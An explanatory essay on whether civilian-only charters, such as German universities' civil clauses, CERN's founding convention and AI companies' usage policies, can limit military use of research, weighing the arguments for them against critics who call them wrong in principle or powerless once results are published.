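# Can civilian-only charters restrict military use of AI research?

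## What a civilian-only charter is and what it can act on

A civilian-only charter is a founding text, statute, treaty article or standing policy that limits an institution to non-military work. Most examples are German. A German university's commitment of this kind is called a *Zivilklausel*, or civil clause, and may appear in a senate resolution, the university's constitution or state law. The founding treaty of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, bans military work. Some AI companies limit military use of their models in their customer terms.

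Whether a civilian-only charter changes what an army can do with research depends on what the charter covers. Most of the argument over these charters is instead about whether institutions should have them.

### How the charters came about

The oldest German case was imposed by the occupying powers, which banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin when it opened in 1946 because its predecessor had worked on the V2 rocket. Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), who want civil clauses kept, recount this history in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*. They also describe a second case from 1956, when Allied pressure on the West German government led to a rule limiting the new nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe to peaceful purposes.

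The Science Council of Japan, which the country's scientific community set up in 1949, vowed in 1950 to take no part in research for war. It issued another declaration in 1967. The declarations' titles, as listed in Komorida (2017), *The Socience Counsil of Japan on ATLA research fund, Ministry of Defense*, show that the scope widened from research that has war as its aim to research for military purposes, which also covers what armies do besides fight. The council returned to the subject after the defence ministry began to fund university research in 2015, and its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) upheld both declarations.

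Berlin and Darmstadt restricted military research before Bremen adopted its clause in 1986, although Bremen often gets the credit for the first German university clause, for instance in the newspaper report *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* (Böhm, 2026). The Allies ordered the restriction in Berlin, and Darmstadt's university assembly voted in February 1973 to refuse military contract research and any project under military secrecy. According to the executive of Bremen's student body (AStA Universität Bremen, 2014), the state government wanted space research at the university, and the academic senate agreed only with the clause attached because it expected military projects to follow.

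Clauses then stayed rare for two decades. AStA Universität Paderborn's *Civil Clause*, a student guide, counts 12 universities with a clause in 2009 and more than 70 today. Altmann and colleagues also count more than 70, including research institutes. Most of the growth came between 2011 and 2014. *Introducing civil clauses against expanding military research at German Universities* (Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl, 2018) links it to student campaigns and to press reports in 2013 that the Pentagon and the German defence ministry were funding more and more research at state universities. Even so, only 14% of 426 institutions had a clause around 2021, according to IMI, a German group that campaigns against militarisation.

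The number of civilian-only clauses may now be near its peak. In July 2026 Paderborn's senate was considering a proposal to replace "exclusively committed to civilian and peaceful purposes" with a sentence about contributing to a peaceful and democratic society. Kassel's senate voted in November to change its clause (dpa-AFX, *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel*, 2026). On 3 December the Christian Democrats and the liberal FDP in Bremen announced that they want to abolish the clause there. According to Böhm, the state's science senator, a Green politician who moved to write the clause into state law in 2015, also wants to abolish it.

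### Four points where a rule can act

Research is dual use when it serves both civilian and military ends. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl give the example of American football helmets with pouches of a fluid that softens blows to the head, an idea the researcher had while working on helmets and body armour for soldiers. AI research could also move in the other direction, from civilian to military use. Suppose a university group finds a better way to train a program to pick out small, faint shapes in images. With little changed except the training images, the same method could help a hospital find tumours earlier in lung scans and an air force find vehicles under trees in drone footage.

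The group's method is basic research, which seeks general knowledge without a particular application in mind. Downstream use is use by others after the institution has released the result, as when the hospital and the air force use the method.

Between the first grant application and the air force there are four points at which a rule can take hold.

A civilian-only charter can act first on funding. German universities depend heavily on third-party funds, the grants and contracts that come on top of their basic budget, and a university can decline such funds from a defence ministry or an arms company. A charter can next cover which topics staff take on and whom they work with. It can then cover how results are released. A research group can keep its method secret, describe it in a paper, or publish the trained model with open weights, so that anyone can download and run it without the developer.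 It can also offer a hosted model, which users reach only through a service that the developer or a partner can monitor and cut off. Finally, a charter can address how others use the results. A licence can include a field-of-use restriction, which forbids certain kinds of use, and an AI company can set a usage policy for its customers.

An institution has less control over research as it moves from funding to use. It can refuse money, drop projects and decide how to release results on its own authority, but it usually cannot take a publication back. Controlling how others use the results depends on their compliance, which in practice requires a contract, a technical lock or a court.

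### Three tests, one project

A rule about money or work also needs a way to tell military projects from civilian ones. Three are in use, and people who argue about civil clauses often switch between them without noticing.

The funder test is based on who pays for the research. Its clearest statement comes from the student parliament at the University of Bremen (Studierendenrat der Universität Bremen, 2013), which was protesting against Pentagon-funded research. The parliament held that one must judge a contract by the funder's interests, so work for the military or the arms industry cannot count as independent basic research, whatever its content.

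The purpose test is based on what the project is for. Hubig (2012), a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, defines a purpose as a state of affairs that somebody wants and thinks achievable. A purpose is military if achieving it requires violent means, and civilian if a free society can settle conflicts over it without violence.

The use test is based on what anyone could do with the result. Critics tend to describe civil clauses in these terms. Horn (2012) writes that the clauses reject all research that is intended for military use or could be used that way. Herzmann (2011), in *Friedlichkeitsforderungen an die universitäre Forschung als rechtliche Sackgasse*, also describes them as covering research that somebody could exploit for military use.

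Suppose the image-recognition group wants to find tumours in scans. The defence ministry offers to pay because it runs hospitals for soldiers, and it lets the group publish everything. Under the funder test, the university must refuse. Under the purpose test, it may accept, because finding tumours requires no violence. Under the use test, it must refuse because the method would also find vehicles.

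If the health ministry funds the same code instead, the result of the funder test reverses, but the results of the other two tests stay the same. If a civilian science foundation funds the group while it tunes its program to recognise tanks, the project passes the funder test and fails the other two.

The use test rejects all three versions. It is the only test based on what an army could do with the work, so a university that applied it strictly would have to give up a large part of its computer science. The funder test is easy to apply because the funder is known, but the source of funding is a poor guide to where the method ends up. The purpose test falls between these two and depends on researchers describing their aims honestly.

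Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl, who regard civilian and military research as a continuum, relay four questions instead of a single test: who funds the research, who sets the topic, who controls the results, and who decides on publication. For the defence ministry's tumour grant, only the answer to the funding question is military. This seems to describe the project more fairly than a yes or no would, but a committee would still have to decide how many military answers are too many.

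### Four texts compared

In the Bremen resolution of 14 May 1986, reproduced in German in Hochschulen für den Frieden's *Bestehende Zivilklauseln*, the academic senate rejects any participation in research with a military use or aim. It also calls on members of the university to refuse research topics and funds that "can" serve armament. The resolution therefore covers both funding and research, and the word "can" makes possible use the test. In 1991 the senate extended it to appointments, stating that applicants were not to do military research at Bremen and preferably should not come from that field. The senate reaffirmed the 1986 principles in 2012, but in a milder form. According to the University of Bremen's *Civilian Clause Confirmed* (2012), suspect topics and funds are to be "put up for discussion and where need be rejected", so a possible military use became a reason to discuss a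 project rather than refuse it outright.

Tübingen's clause, which students demanded and the senate adopted in January 2010, is much looser. Under it, teaching, research and study "should serve peaceful purposes", enrich the coexistence of peoples and proceed with an awareness of the natural foundations of life (Universität Tübingen, 2013). It doesn't mention the military, money or publication. IMI calls this a peace clause, which sets an aim, rather than a civil clause, which sets a prohibition.

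Much depends on how "peaceful" is interpreted. When a Bremen university planned a degree programme with the armed forces, a lawyer concluded that the word in the Bremen rules meant "non-military" and ruled out any cooperation. The state government replied that the German army is a defensive force that keeps the peace, by military means if necessary. Under the government's interpretation, a Tübingen researcher could work for the army and still comply with the clause.

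Darmstadt's drafters tried to solve this problem with definitions. The clause, which TU Darmstadt (2012) announced that October, binds research, teaching and study "exclusively" to peaceful goals, adds that they "should" fulfil civilian purposes, and directs research towards civilian use, above all in the development and optimisation of technical systems. Under the guidelines in AStA TU Darmstadt's *Eine Zivilklausel an der TU Darmstadt*, "exclusively" makes the peaceful goal strict, while "should" allows exceptions to the civilian purpose. A researcher may therefore pursue a military purpose that serves peace, such as protection, supply, reconnaissance or immediate defence, if the researcher can justify it in public. The guidelines also call for military applications to be weighed in the steps that follow basic research. A general image-recognition method would probably pass without much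 discussion, and the questions would start when somebody began to optimise it for a task.

The same motion repealed the Darmstadt resolution of 1973. The old rule was crude, but it covered military contracts and military secrecy, which anyone can check, while the new one covers aims. The guidelines include concerns about military funding, but the clause itself doesn't mention money.

CERN's rule is the shortest. Under Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and the same sentence obliges it to publish its results or make them generally available. The rule therefore covers both CERN's work and the release of its results, which must be open to everyone, including militaries. The convention restricts funding only slightly, by barring the director-general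 from accepting gifts whose conditions conflict with CERN's purposes. Member states have more freedom than CERN, since they need not share information when they think that doing so would harm their security.

| Text | Money accepted | Work done | Form of release | Use by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bremen, 1986 | Yes, members should refuse funds that can serve armament | Yes | No | No |
| Tübingen, 2010 | No | Yes, as an aim | No | No |
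| Darmstadt, 2012 | No | Yes, with exceptions for justified military purposes | No | No |
| CERN, 1953 | Only the conditions on gifts | Yes | Yes, a duty to publish | No |

The last column contains no rules. Bremen's senate and Darmstadt's assembly both considered later military use, but as a reason for their own researchers to refuse or redirect a project. Neither text places a duty on outside users. JINR, an international nuclear research institute in Dubna, Russia, goes further in its wording. It declares that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes", a line that Altmann and colleagues quote with approval. But this seems to bind only the institute and perhaps its member states, since an engineer elsewhere who reads a JINR paper has not agreed to it.

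The count of "more than 70" German clauses includes both Tübingen's sentence and Bremen's resolution. It is therefore the number of institutions that have made some commitment to peace or civilian work, and the number that forbid military research must be smaller.

### Restraining the institution, restraining the military

The question of whether civilian-only charters restrict military use of research has two parts. The first is whether a charter leads the university to turn down contracts and projects that it would otherwise have taken. The second is whether it causes any armed force to go without something, or to get it later or at a higher price.

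An institution can follow a civilian-only charter without restricting military use, or restrict military use without having such a charter. If the image-recognition group takes only health ministry money, works only on tumours and publishes in full, it keeps to the Tübingen, Darmstadt and CERN texts, though not to a strict reading of Bremen's "can". An arms company can still download the paper. IMI, which supports the clauses, describes this as normal, saying that military research mostly relies on civilian basic research and pays for its own studies only where something looks useful for weapons technology. Conversely, a company might sell a hosted model to an army and cut off its use for targeting. That company does military work, so it has no civilian-only charter in the strict sense, but it may restrict the army more than the university does.

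Some defenders of civil clauses want only to keep military research out of their own institution. Hubig quotes Ernst Schmachtenberg, then rector of the technical university in Aachen, who wanted any armaments research that politicians call for to be done at dedicated institutes rather than at universities like his. Hubig compares a university with a civil clause to a transport system with a limited timetable, which does not take away a traveller's freedom as long as other systems are running. This is a good answer to the complaint that clauses coerce researchers, but it relies on the research being possible elsewhere, which is the problem for anyone who hopes to hold back an army.

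A restraint on the institution affects the military only if the institution has something that the armed forces cannot read in a journal or get from another supplier. Once a laboratory has published a method in full, it can withhold only its data, its equipment, and the time and skill of its staff.

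## The case for civilian-only charters

Supporters of civilian-only charters repeatedly make five arguments. Altmann and colleagues collected many of them for the Science4Peace Forum, a group of scientists that took up the subject after the European Commission and the German research ministry called in 2024 for closer ties between civilian and military research. Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran (2026) make similar arguments in *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* for Scientists for Future, a network of scientists who campaign on sustainability. Jürgen Scheffran, a researcher at Hamburg, contributed to both papers, so their agreement counts for a little less than agreement between two separate groups would.

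### Answering for what one takes part in

The argument from responsibility goes roughly like this:

1. People who make a harm possible share responsibility for it, even if somebody else decides to inflict it.
2. Modern weapons depend on scientists, who in turn depend on institutions for salaries, equipment and students.
3. So an institution that takes on military work shares responsibility for what armed forces do with it, and should refuse the work if it doesn't want to answer for that.

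Altmann and colleagues use the example of nuclear weapons, which politicians decided to build but scientists made possible. In 1957, eighteen German physicists, including Max Born and Otto Hahn, declared that none of them would help produce, test or use such weapons. The Science Council of Japan cited remorse over scientists' wartime work as a reason for its early vows. Its 1967 declaration followed news that the US military had funded the Physical Society of Japan, according to The Japan Times (2017).

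Two AI researchers, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), extend the argument to their own field in *The implicated scientist*. They borrow the idea of an "implicated subject", somebody who contributes to or benefits from a harmful system without controlling it. They argue that AI researchers are implicated through grants, high salaries and a research community they share with weapons makers, and they want colleagues to act on this rather than feel guilty about it.

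The first premise has no obvious stopping point. If indirect contributions count, then so does publishing a general method for recognising objects in images, which most charters allow. Altmann and colleagues draw a different line, between good military work, such as helping with arms control or checking that a country has disarmed, and bad military work, such as helping to test weapons. A strict civilian-only charter would rule out both.

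### Secrecy and the choice of topics

Another argument is that science needs researchers to be free to choose their questions and publish the answers. Military funders want results that are useful to them and often want to keep those results secret. Universities that are short of money will adapt to what the funder wants, so on this view they should not take military money at all.

Brosius and colleagues explain how universities adapt to their funders. German universities receive about €11 billion a year in third-party funds. Most of this money pays for fixed-term jobs, so staff always need the next grant and have a reason to produce work the funder likes. Universities then put more of their own basic budget into fields that promise further grants. A funder can therefore change what a university studies without ordering it to.

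Any large funder could have this effect, and the Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties organisation, also complains about third-party funding in general in *Kriegsrelevante Forschung an deutschen Universitäten* (2014). But it sees a special problem with arms companies because they want secrecy and hope to use even pure basic research in their products. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at the DESY accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, adds in the paper by Altmann and colleagues that military work would force DESY to restrict access to its facilities. It could also make the laboratory a target for cyberattacks or, in a war, physical attacks. DESY's directors asked in June 2024 whether the laboratory should stay purely civilian, and opponents soon started a petition.

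The evidence that military funding steers research is better than the evidence for secrecy. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia rely on an analysis of the US defence department's calls for AI research between 2007 and 2023. Even in programmes labelled as basic research, proposals seemed to do better if they matched the department's objectives, and some calls listed training students "for the defense workforce" among the criteria. The University of Michigan's science and technology policy programme (STPP, 2026) came to a similar view of the university's partnership with Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. It found that security agencies fund work that looks unrelated to weapons because they expect to use it one day, and that their money encourages researchers to change direction. However, calls for proposals only show what a funder wants, not what the same researchers would have studied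 with other money.

The secrecy premise is more disputed. In 2017 the Science Council of Japan criticised the defence ministry's research fund because ministry officials, not outside experts, managed the projects. It feared interference with the direction and confidentiality of research. *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021) lists the ministry's assurances that researchers may publish, they receive no secret information, nobody will classify their results, and programme officers will not intervene in the research. If the ministry keeps these promises, the secrecy premise is false for this fund, but the steering premise still holds because the ministry picks projects that look useful for future defence equipment. The fund's budget also grew from ¥300 million in 2015 to ¥11 billion in 2017, according to The Japan Times.

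If the harm comes from steering, a ban isn't the only possible remedy. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), a paper by a group of AI researchers, proposes that universities treat military money as many already treat industry money, with ethics training and administrative oversight. It explicitly does not ask universities to give up the money. Supporters of a ban need to explain why oversight would fail, and their best answer is probably secrecy, since a university can't openly debate a project that it has promised not to describe.

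### Cover for people who refuse

Suppose the leader of an image-recognition group accepts a contract for targeting software, and a doctoral student doesn't want to work on it. Without a rule, the student has to argue with the person who supervises their thesis and decides on their next contract. If the university has a civil clause, the student can point to it, and the argument is about university policy instead of the student's own scruples.

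The third argument is that scientists disagree about war, and a written rule spreads the burden of refusing military work across the institution instead of leaving it to those who refuse. FONAS, an association of German-speaking researchers on disarmament and international security, warned in a February 2025 statement, summarised by Altmann and colleagues, that without civil clauses the responsibility would fall on individual scientists just as militarily relevant work increasingly brings grants and career advancement. Glazov describes the same problem for physicists who chose DESY because it was civilian. If that changed, they would have to work against their beliefs or leave a place where they have spent much of their careers.

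Some supporters go further and appeal to the German constitution, which bars the state from forcing anyone into armed service against their conscience. A congress of civil clause supporters in Frankfurt in March 2024 applied this principle to research and study. The analogy is loose, because a university job isn't conscription.

Brosius and colleagues distinguish people who reject all military projects except disarmament, people who accept purely defensive ones, and people who accept the use of force for wider national interests. A civilian-only charter protects the first group by limiting the other two. A right to opt out would protect the first group without binding anybody else, at least where students could use it without harming their prospects. Brosius and colleagues think that Darmstadt's approach, which requires researchers to disclose and discuss possible military uses, best respects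 freedom of conscience.

No rule backed AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers when he refused military funding. He had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War and became a Quaker in 1975. According to Mackenzie's *A Focus on Trust*, Kuipers worked at MIT on a "cognitive map", a way for a robot to represent the space around it from sensor data alone. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, funded a postdoctoral year. Afterwards, the only sponsors he could find were agencies that wanted the technology for cruise missiles, and he resolved never to take military money again. He later supervised 37 doctoral students at Texas and Michigan.

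"Certainly there is virtuous research funded by military agencies," Kuipers told Trinity News, a Dublin student newspaper. He refuses military money even for harmless work because he regards the refusal as a "testimony", which only works if other people can see and understand it. This is the best defence of the funder test, because outsiders can check who pays. It is weaker if the aim is to keep the cognitive map out of missiles, since refusing a grant doesn't stop readers who already know the idea from using it.

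His career shows that refusal is possible, but not that it is easy for everyone, since he had other projects to turn to in his part of AI. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia recommend civilian government grants, foundations and other sources, but accept that some researchers, especially junior ones, can't avoid military money.

Public refusals on this scale seem to be rare, even though many researchers sympathise with them. *The Social Responsibility of Game AI*, a 2021 paper by researchers who build AI for games, calls on colleagues to help one another move away from defence funding, even for work with no military content. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found that fewer than 1% of those who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons said they would do nothing if their own organisation took it up, though it is much easier to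 say this in a survey than to turn down a grant.

### Rival states in one laboratory

Large scientific facilities need money and people from many countries. Scientists from states hostile to each other can share a facility only if they trust that the work won't strengthen the other side's army. A ban on military work makes this cooperation possible by giving them a reason for that trust.

CERN is the main evidence for civilian-only charters. John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, writes in the paper by Altmann and colleagues that about 12,000 outside researchers from over 100 countries work on its projects, and that it has hosted teams from India and Pakistan and from Iran and the United States. He also reports that talks between CERN's director-general and a possible partner ended early when the hosts revealed that they worked on military lasers, and that contact with another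 institute ended when CERN found out that it worked on ballistic missiles. CERN does work with some institutes that also do military research, but only with their civilian groups, which are fenced off from the military ones.

These cases show that the rule affects CERN's choice of partners, but it is harder to tell whether the rule produces the trust. CERN studies particles that have no obvious military use, and physicists who want to use its machines have few other places to go. An AI laboratory that copied the sentence into its statutes would probably get less trust, because rivals would have better reasons to worry about its results.

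CERN's civilian status also didn't protect cooperation when governments turned against it. At the end of 2023, its council decided not to renew agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes, although the convention hadn't changed. Altmann and colleagues object strongly to the decision. CERN's experience suggests that a civilian rule may be necessary for rivals to work together but isn't enough.

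### The constitution's commitment to peace

The last argument is specific to Germany. The preamble of its 1949 constitution commits the country to world peace, and Article 26 makes acts unconstitutional if they are both suited and intended to disturb the peaceful coexistence of peoples, above all preparing a war of aggression. Article 5 protects the freedom of research. Supporters read the two articles together and conclude that a university with a civil clause carries out the constitution without restricting anyone's freedom. The Humanistische Union calls the clause a way to express the duty of peace. Altmann and colleagues add that research isn't really free if a shortage of money pushes universities into military contracts.

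This argument is better support for allowing civil clauses than for requiring them. Brosius and colleagues write that military research could well be suited to disturbing the peace, but Article 26 also requires the intention to do so. They also quote Article 17a, which allows defence laws to restrict some basic rights, so the constitution provides for an armed defence. A university can commit itself to peaceful research without every university having to. Whether it may impose that choice on its professors is a separate legal question, on which the constitutional lawyer Erhard Denninger wrote an opinion in 2009.

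### The reply to "everything is dual use"

The most common objection to civilian-only charters is that nearly any research could help an army, so a ban on military research must forbid either everything or nothing. Supporters reply that institutions can apply a charter by considering a project's aims and whom they work with, rather than every possible use of the research.

The Humanistische Union would look at a project's funding, topic, publication, aim and methods, and at what participants report. The first three also appear in the four questions that Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl relay. Brosius and colleagues sort projects into four groups. They would not restrict purely civilian and basic research, though they note that virus research shows that even basic work can be dangerous. Where military use is possible, they want researchers to consider that use and be free to refuse. Where military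 use is planned, they want someone to weigh the gain in security against the risk of misuse. They think research that the military commissions or controls should generally stay out of civilian universities.

As a practical check for the cases in between, they consider the risk of one-sided military misuse to be low if neither the funder nor an ethics committee limits open publication of all the results. Scheffran suggests a more technical method of finding the points where civilian and military development diverge and defining them by measurable parameters, as export controls do. For the image-recognition group, one such point might be the step from finding shapes in still scans to tracking a moving vehicle from a drone.

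This is a convincing answer to the "everything or nothing" objection. Some cases are clear even if others aren't, and CERN didn't need a theory of dual use to turn down a missile institute. In 2024 the German Rectors' Conference even cited the lack of a workable definition of dual-use research as a reason to keep civilian and military funding apart, though in April 2026 it changed its position and supported closer links.

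But this reply involves large concessions. Scheffran admits that civil clauses can't rule out the military relevance of civilian research, and claims only that they raise the barriers to military research and strengthen the alternatives. Brosius and colleagues admit that a plain ban on military projects, the easiest kind of clause to apply, ignores dual use in basic research. Their publication check is an even larger concession because it addresses only "one-sided" use, and open publication prevents that by making results available to every army.

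They seem comfortable with this. They write that military experts in Germany used to pick what they needed out of open civilian research, and universities avoided secrecy, conflicts of conscience and limits on cooperation.

A charter that judges only aims and partners fits badly with the argument from responsibility, though. Altmann and colleagues ask scientists to answer for how others apply their results, and such a charter covers only part of that responsibility. For the rest, they ask scientists to speak out publicly when somebody uses their results for war.

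### What supporters expect to happen

Supporters rarely make testable predictions, but their arguments imply three. Compared with similar institutions without a charter, those with one should take less military money, have fewer secret projects, and have staff and committees that turn down more military work.

The prediction about money follows most directly from the Humanistische Union's definition of a civil clause, which includes refusing funds from the military and the arms industry. In 2014, the group also reported that Pentagon money had gone to German universities with civil clauses, which counts against the prediction, or at least against those clauses. Another way to check the prediction is to count university applications to the Japanese defence ministry's fund.

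Brosius and colleagues expect that if universities abolish their civilian-only clauses, the military will influence research topics, less research will criticize those in power, debate will narrow, researchers will have duties of confidentiality, and open international exchange will be blocked. Universities that are now weakening their clauses will test these predictions, as long as somebody can find out about the confidential contracts.

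Refusals are the hardest to interpret. Brosius and colleagues expect clauses to work in practice through ethics committees for security-relevant research, which apply their own institution's rules. Germany has 122 such committees. But if a clause deters researchers from applying for military money, the committee will have nothing to refuse, and its record will look the same as that of a committee that ignores the clause.

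Supporters make no comparable prediction about armies. Brosius and colleagues would leave any really necessary military research to the armed forces' own universities, the arms industry and contract institutes such as those of the Fraunhofer Society. Glazov also wants military research done at dedicated sites away from cities. The army would then have to find another contractor to replace the university.

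## Two cases against them: wrong in principle, or powerless in practice

Some critics think civilian-only charters harm national defence, and others think they make no difference. The two groups often vote the same way in a university senate, but they can't both be right, because a refused contract can't weaken the country's defence if the army loses nothing by it.

Complaints about research freedom don't have this problem. A rule that stops a professor from taking on a project restricts the professor even if it has no effect on any army, and a rule with no such effect is harder to justify.

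### Whose freedom?

Rieck (2024) makes the fullest case from principle in *Zeitenwende?*, a paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Germany's Christian Democrats. Rieck, a historian at Potsdam, sees a civil clause as a deep intrusion into constitutionally protected freedom of research, so whoever wants one has to justify it. He would also reverse the burden of proof for projects, so that objectors would have to show that a particular project or partner endangers the university's civilian character, instead of researchers having to show that their work is harmless.

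Suppose the leader of the image-recognition group wants to accept the defence ministry's grant for finding tumours. A clause that bans defence money would block the grant without anyone looking at the project. Rieck would let the group leader accept it and would leave any review to colleagues in the institute or faculty, who understand the work best. He doesn't want state parliaments to make these rules, and he thinks student parliaments lack the expertise.

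This is a good argument against the funder test, which does block harmless projects. It is weaker against a clause like Darmstadt's, which is already based on a project's aims and lets researchers justify exceptions in public.

It also assumes that the freedom at stake is the individual researcher's. Universities govern themselves, and their members may want to decide together what kind of institution they work in. At Kassel, 82% of those who voted in a student ballot wanted to keep the civil clause, according to *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), a press release from the staff campaign Zivile Uni Kassel. Hundreds of employees, including nearly 50 professors, signed a petition for it. The draft before the senate no longer explicitly excluded research for military purposes. According to Hog's *Zivilklauseln unter Druck* (2026), it appealed to researchers' own responsibility and encouraged them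 to keep in mind how hard it is to separate civilian from potentially military use. Rieck wants something similar. Such a rule leaves the choice to the group leader, and a doctoral student who objects to the project can no longer cite a rule against it.

Bavarian law forbids universities to adopt civil clauses. It also contained an obligation to cooperate with the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, but the state's constitutional court objected to that obligation while leaving the ban in place. Markus Blume, the science minister, played down the loss. According to the newspaper junge Welt, he said that Bavarian universities want to cooperate out of conviction and had started 30 voluntary projects with the Bundeswehr since the law came into force. That doesn't show the law caused the projects, because interest in defence research was growing across Germany in the same period. If universities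 are as keen as Blume says, it's unclear why the state needs to ban civil clauses.

Opponents of the Bavarian law also appeal to research freedom. The education union GEW Bayern, in *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026), welcomed the ruling because the minister can't dictate what academics research and for whom. Lawyers separately dispute whether the constitution permits civil clauses at all.

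### Trusting a democratic army

Rieck's second complaint is that a general ban on cooperation shows deep distrust of both the Bundeswehr, a constitutional body, and the publicly funded research system. He acknowledges that supporters see civil clauses as a firewall, because German scientists willingly joined the war effort in both world wars. But he thinks they are guarding against something that hasn't happened since German reunification. The federal research ministry spent nearly five times as much on research and development as the defence ministry in 2003, and eight times as much in 2020.

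These figures show that military research declined for a long time, but they stop two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Zivile Uni Kassel describes the current military build-up as Germany's largest since the Second World War, and its members are worried about what universities will do now.

A university can also refuse money without accusing the funder of wrongdoing. Some turn down tobacco companies, which sell a legal product. But critics can fairly object that a ban on all military work treats the army of a democracy under threat like any other army. Roland Koch, a former premier of Hesse, made this objection in 2023, after Kassel ended a joint study programme with the arms makers Krauss-Maffei Wegmann and Rheinmetall. According to the press review in Rieck's paper, Koch called the decision morally wrong given what young Ukrainians were going through.

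Koch's objection is a problem for the argument from responsibility. If a university answers for attacks its research makes possible, it should presumably also answer for attacks its research could have helped stop. Supporters can reply that other institutes will do the defensive work. That may be true, but then they are relying on research they don't want to take part in.

The American version of the argument is about companies. An "any lawful use" term lets the US military use an AI model for anything the law allows, whatever limits the supplier would like to set. Supporters argue that voters choose the government, which answers to Congress and the courts for what the armed forces do, so a company that forbids a lawful use is making military policy without a mandate. The Pentagon's dispute with AI companies is largely about whether suppliers may forbid lawful uses.

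The argument is convincing about who should decide what an army may do, but it doesn't follow that every supplier must help with everything the army is allowed to do. The government can usually buy from someone else. The argument also applies much better to a company that sells to the army and then restricts how the army uses the product than to a university that does no military work, because the university isn't giving the army any instructions.

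### What a country might lose

Only the claim about talent depends on charters having an effect. Klaus Kappen, the chief technology officer of Rheinmetall, told The Japan Times that the civil clause is "a relic of the past". Dorothee Bär, the German research minister, told Reuters that to maintain peace "we cannot afford to impose restrictions on thought and research". She added that the separation from military research was holding back start-ups that want to spin off from universities, though she would leave the final decision to institutions and researchers. Kappen's company would gain from more university partners, so his view alone isn't strong evidence of a loss.

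The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation advises the German government. According to Times Higher Education's *Warning as Germany urged to revisit military research bar* (2024), the commission's 2024 report names the United States and Israel as countries that deliberately promote exchange between civilian and military research and get better results in both. But those countries differ from Germany in many other ways, including how much they spend on defence, so the comparison can't show how much civil clauses hurt Germany's performance.

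Rieck is more cautious than the politicians on his side. He thinks the clauses make universities less competitive with outside research institutes such as the Fraunhofer Society's, where most of the strong applied research already takes place. But he expects defence grants to be too small to make up for universities' low basic funding from the states, and he writes that universities show little interest in working with the military anyway. He thinks abolishing the clauses would help only in the longer term, mainly through the training of experts the country urgently needs.

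That leaves the fairly modest claim that Germany would gain some trained people after some years, but not much research soon. The Kassel study programme, whose students were future employees of arms companies, is an example of how a clause, or the attitude behind it, can affect training. It is unknown how many engineers the country loses this way.

### The argument that charters are powerless

The other case against charters doesn't depend on any opinion of the army. It goes like this:

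1. A charter binds the institution that adopts it, and at most its members and partners.
2. The institution publishes its results.
3. Armies and arms companies can use published results without asking the institution.
4. What they need from the institution is mostly in the publications, and the staff's know-how and help add little.
5. So the charter takes little or nothing away from any army.

The first premise is close to true by definition, and some charters bind even their own institution only loosely. Thuringia's state law asks universities to adopt a civil clause, but according to a document of the state parliament, the Thüringer Landtag, the government does not read this as a ban on research topics that could lead to military use, directly or indirectly. Böhm reports that in Bremen, disputes over cooperation with arms companies kept recurring while the university's own clause was in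 force, so the state wrote one into law.

The second premise holds for most basic research at universities, and a treaty requires it of CERN. An institution could avoid the argument by publishing less, but would give up the openness that supporters of charters want to protect.

Supporters sometimes answer the third premise by appealing to the purpose of the research. Stefan Stache, who sits on Kassel's senate for the trade union list, concedes in the Zivile Uni Kassel press release that armies have always been able to use civilian goods. He thinks what matters is the purpose of the research, and that people can still tell civilian purposes from military ones. A committee can probably sort most projects this way, but a project's civilian purpose doesn't stop an arms company from using the paper for its own ends. Michal Kucera, the vice-president for research at Bremen, which has one of the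 best-known clauses, told Times Higher Education that nobody could name any research to him that isn't potentially dual use.

So the conclusion depends mainly on premise 4.

### Is the published text enough?

The evidence on premise 4 is indirect, and most of it comes from people with an interest in the answer. Armies keep asking for more than papers, which is one reason to doubt the premise. If reading papers were enough, the Bundeswehr would have little reason to enter 30 projects with Bavarian universities, and the Japanese defence ministry would have little reason to pay for research that it lets academics publish. They may want to steer topics, meet future recruits or get help applying a method, all of which a university can refuse.

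Another reason is that knowledge about weapons and vehicles tends to stay with the people who have worked on them. Rieck writes that German aerospace expertise survived the post-war years at universities, until a reorganisation from 1955 onwards gradually moved the research into what is now the German Aerospace Center. If papers alone could have preserved that expertise, it would have mattered much less where the experts worked.

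Gerald Kirchner, who heads a peace research centre at the University of Hamburg, says in Times Higher Education that because Germany has kept civilian and military research apart, its universities largely lack "competence for military research" and don't attract military funding. If he's right, decades of separation have kept universities from learning how to do military work, which also leaves them with less expertise to withhold. Civil clauses are only one part of that separation, so they can't account for all of its effects.

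The German Rectors' Conference (HRK), which represents 272 universities, also seems to reject premise 4. In *On security-related research and development at universities* (2026), its members call universities the main pool of talent for security professions and describe their involvement as a key prerequisite for making full use of publicly funded research. They also ask for new funding programmes, so they have a reason to stress how much universities can contribute.

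On the other side, the sociologist Gerald Wagner has argued that civil clauses aren't the main reason public universities are unlikely partners for the military. As Rieck's press review summarises him, armaments research is a very specific kind of government research, and public universities are hardly the right place for it. This suggests that the know-how armies need most is already in their own institutes and suppliers, which can take a published idea and do the remaining work themselves, not that know-how is unimportant. That would support the same conclusion, but on the different premise that others can provide the same help.

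For AI research, much depends on what a group releases. If the image-recognition group publishes only a paper, an arms company has to rebuild the program and may miss unwritten details, such as how the group cleaned the training images. If the group also publishes its code and open weights, the company can start with a working program. The company still has to retrain the program on drone footage and find out why it mistakes tractors for tanks. The group's staff could probably speed that up, but a company with competent engineers can do it without them.

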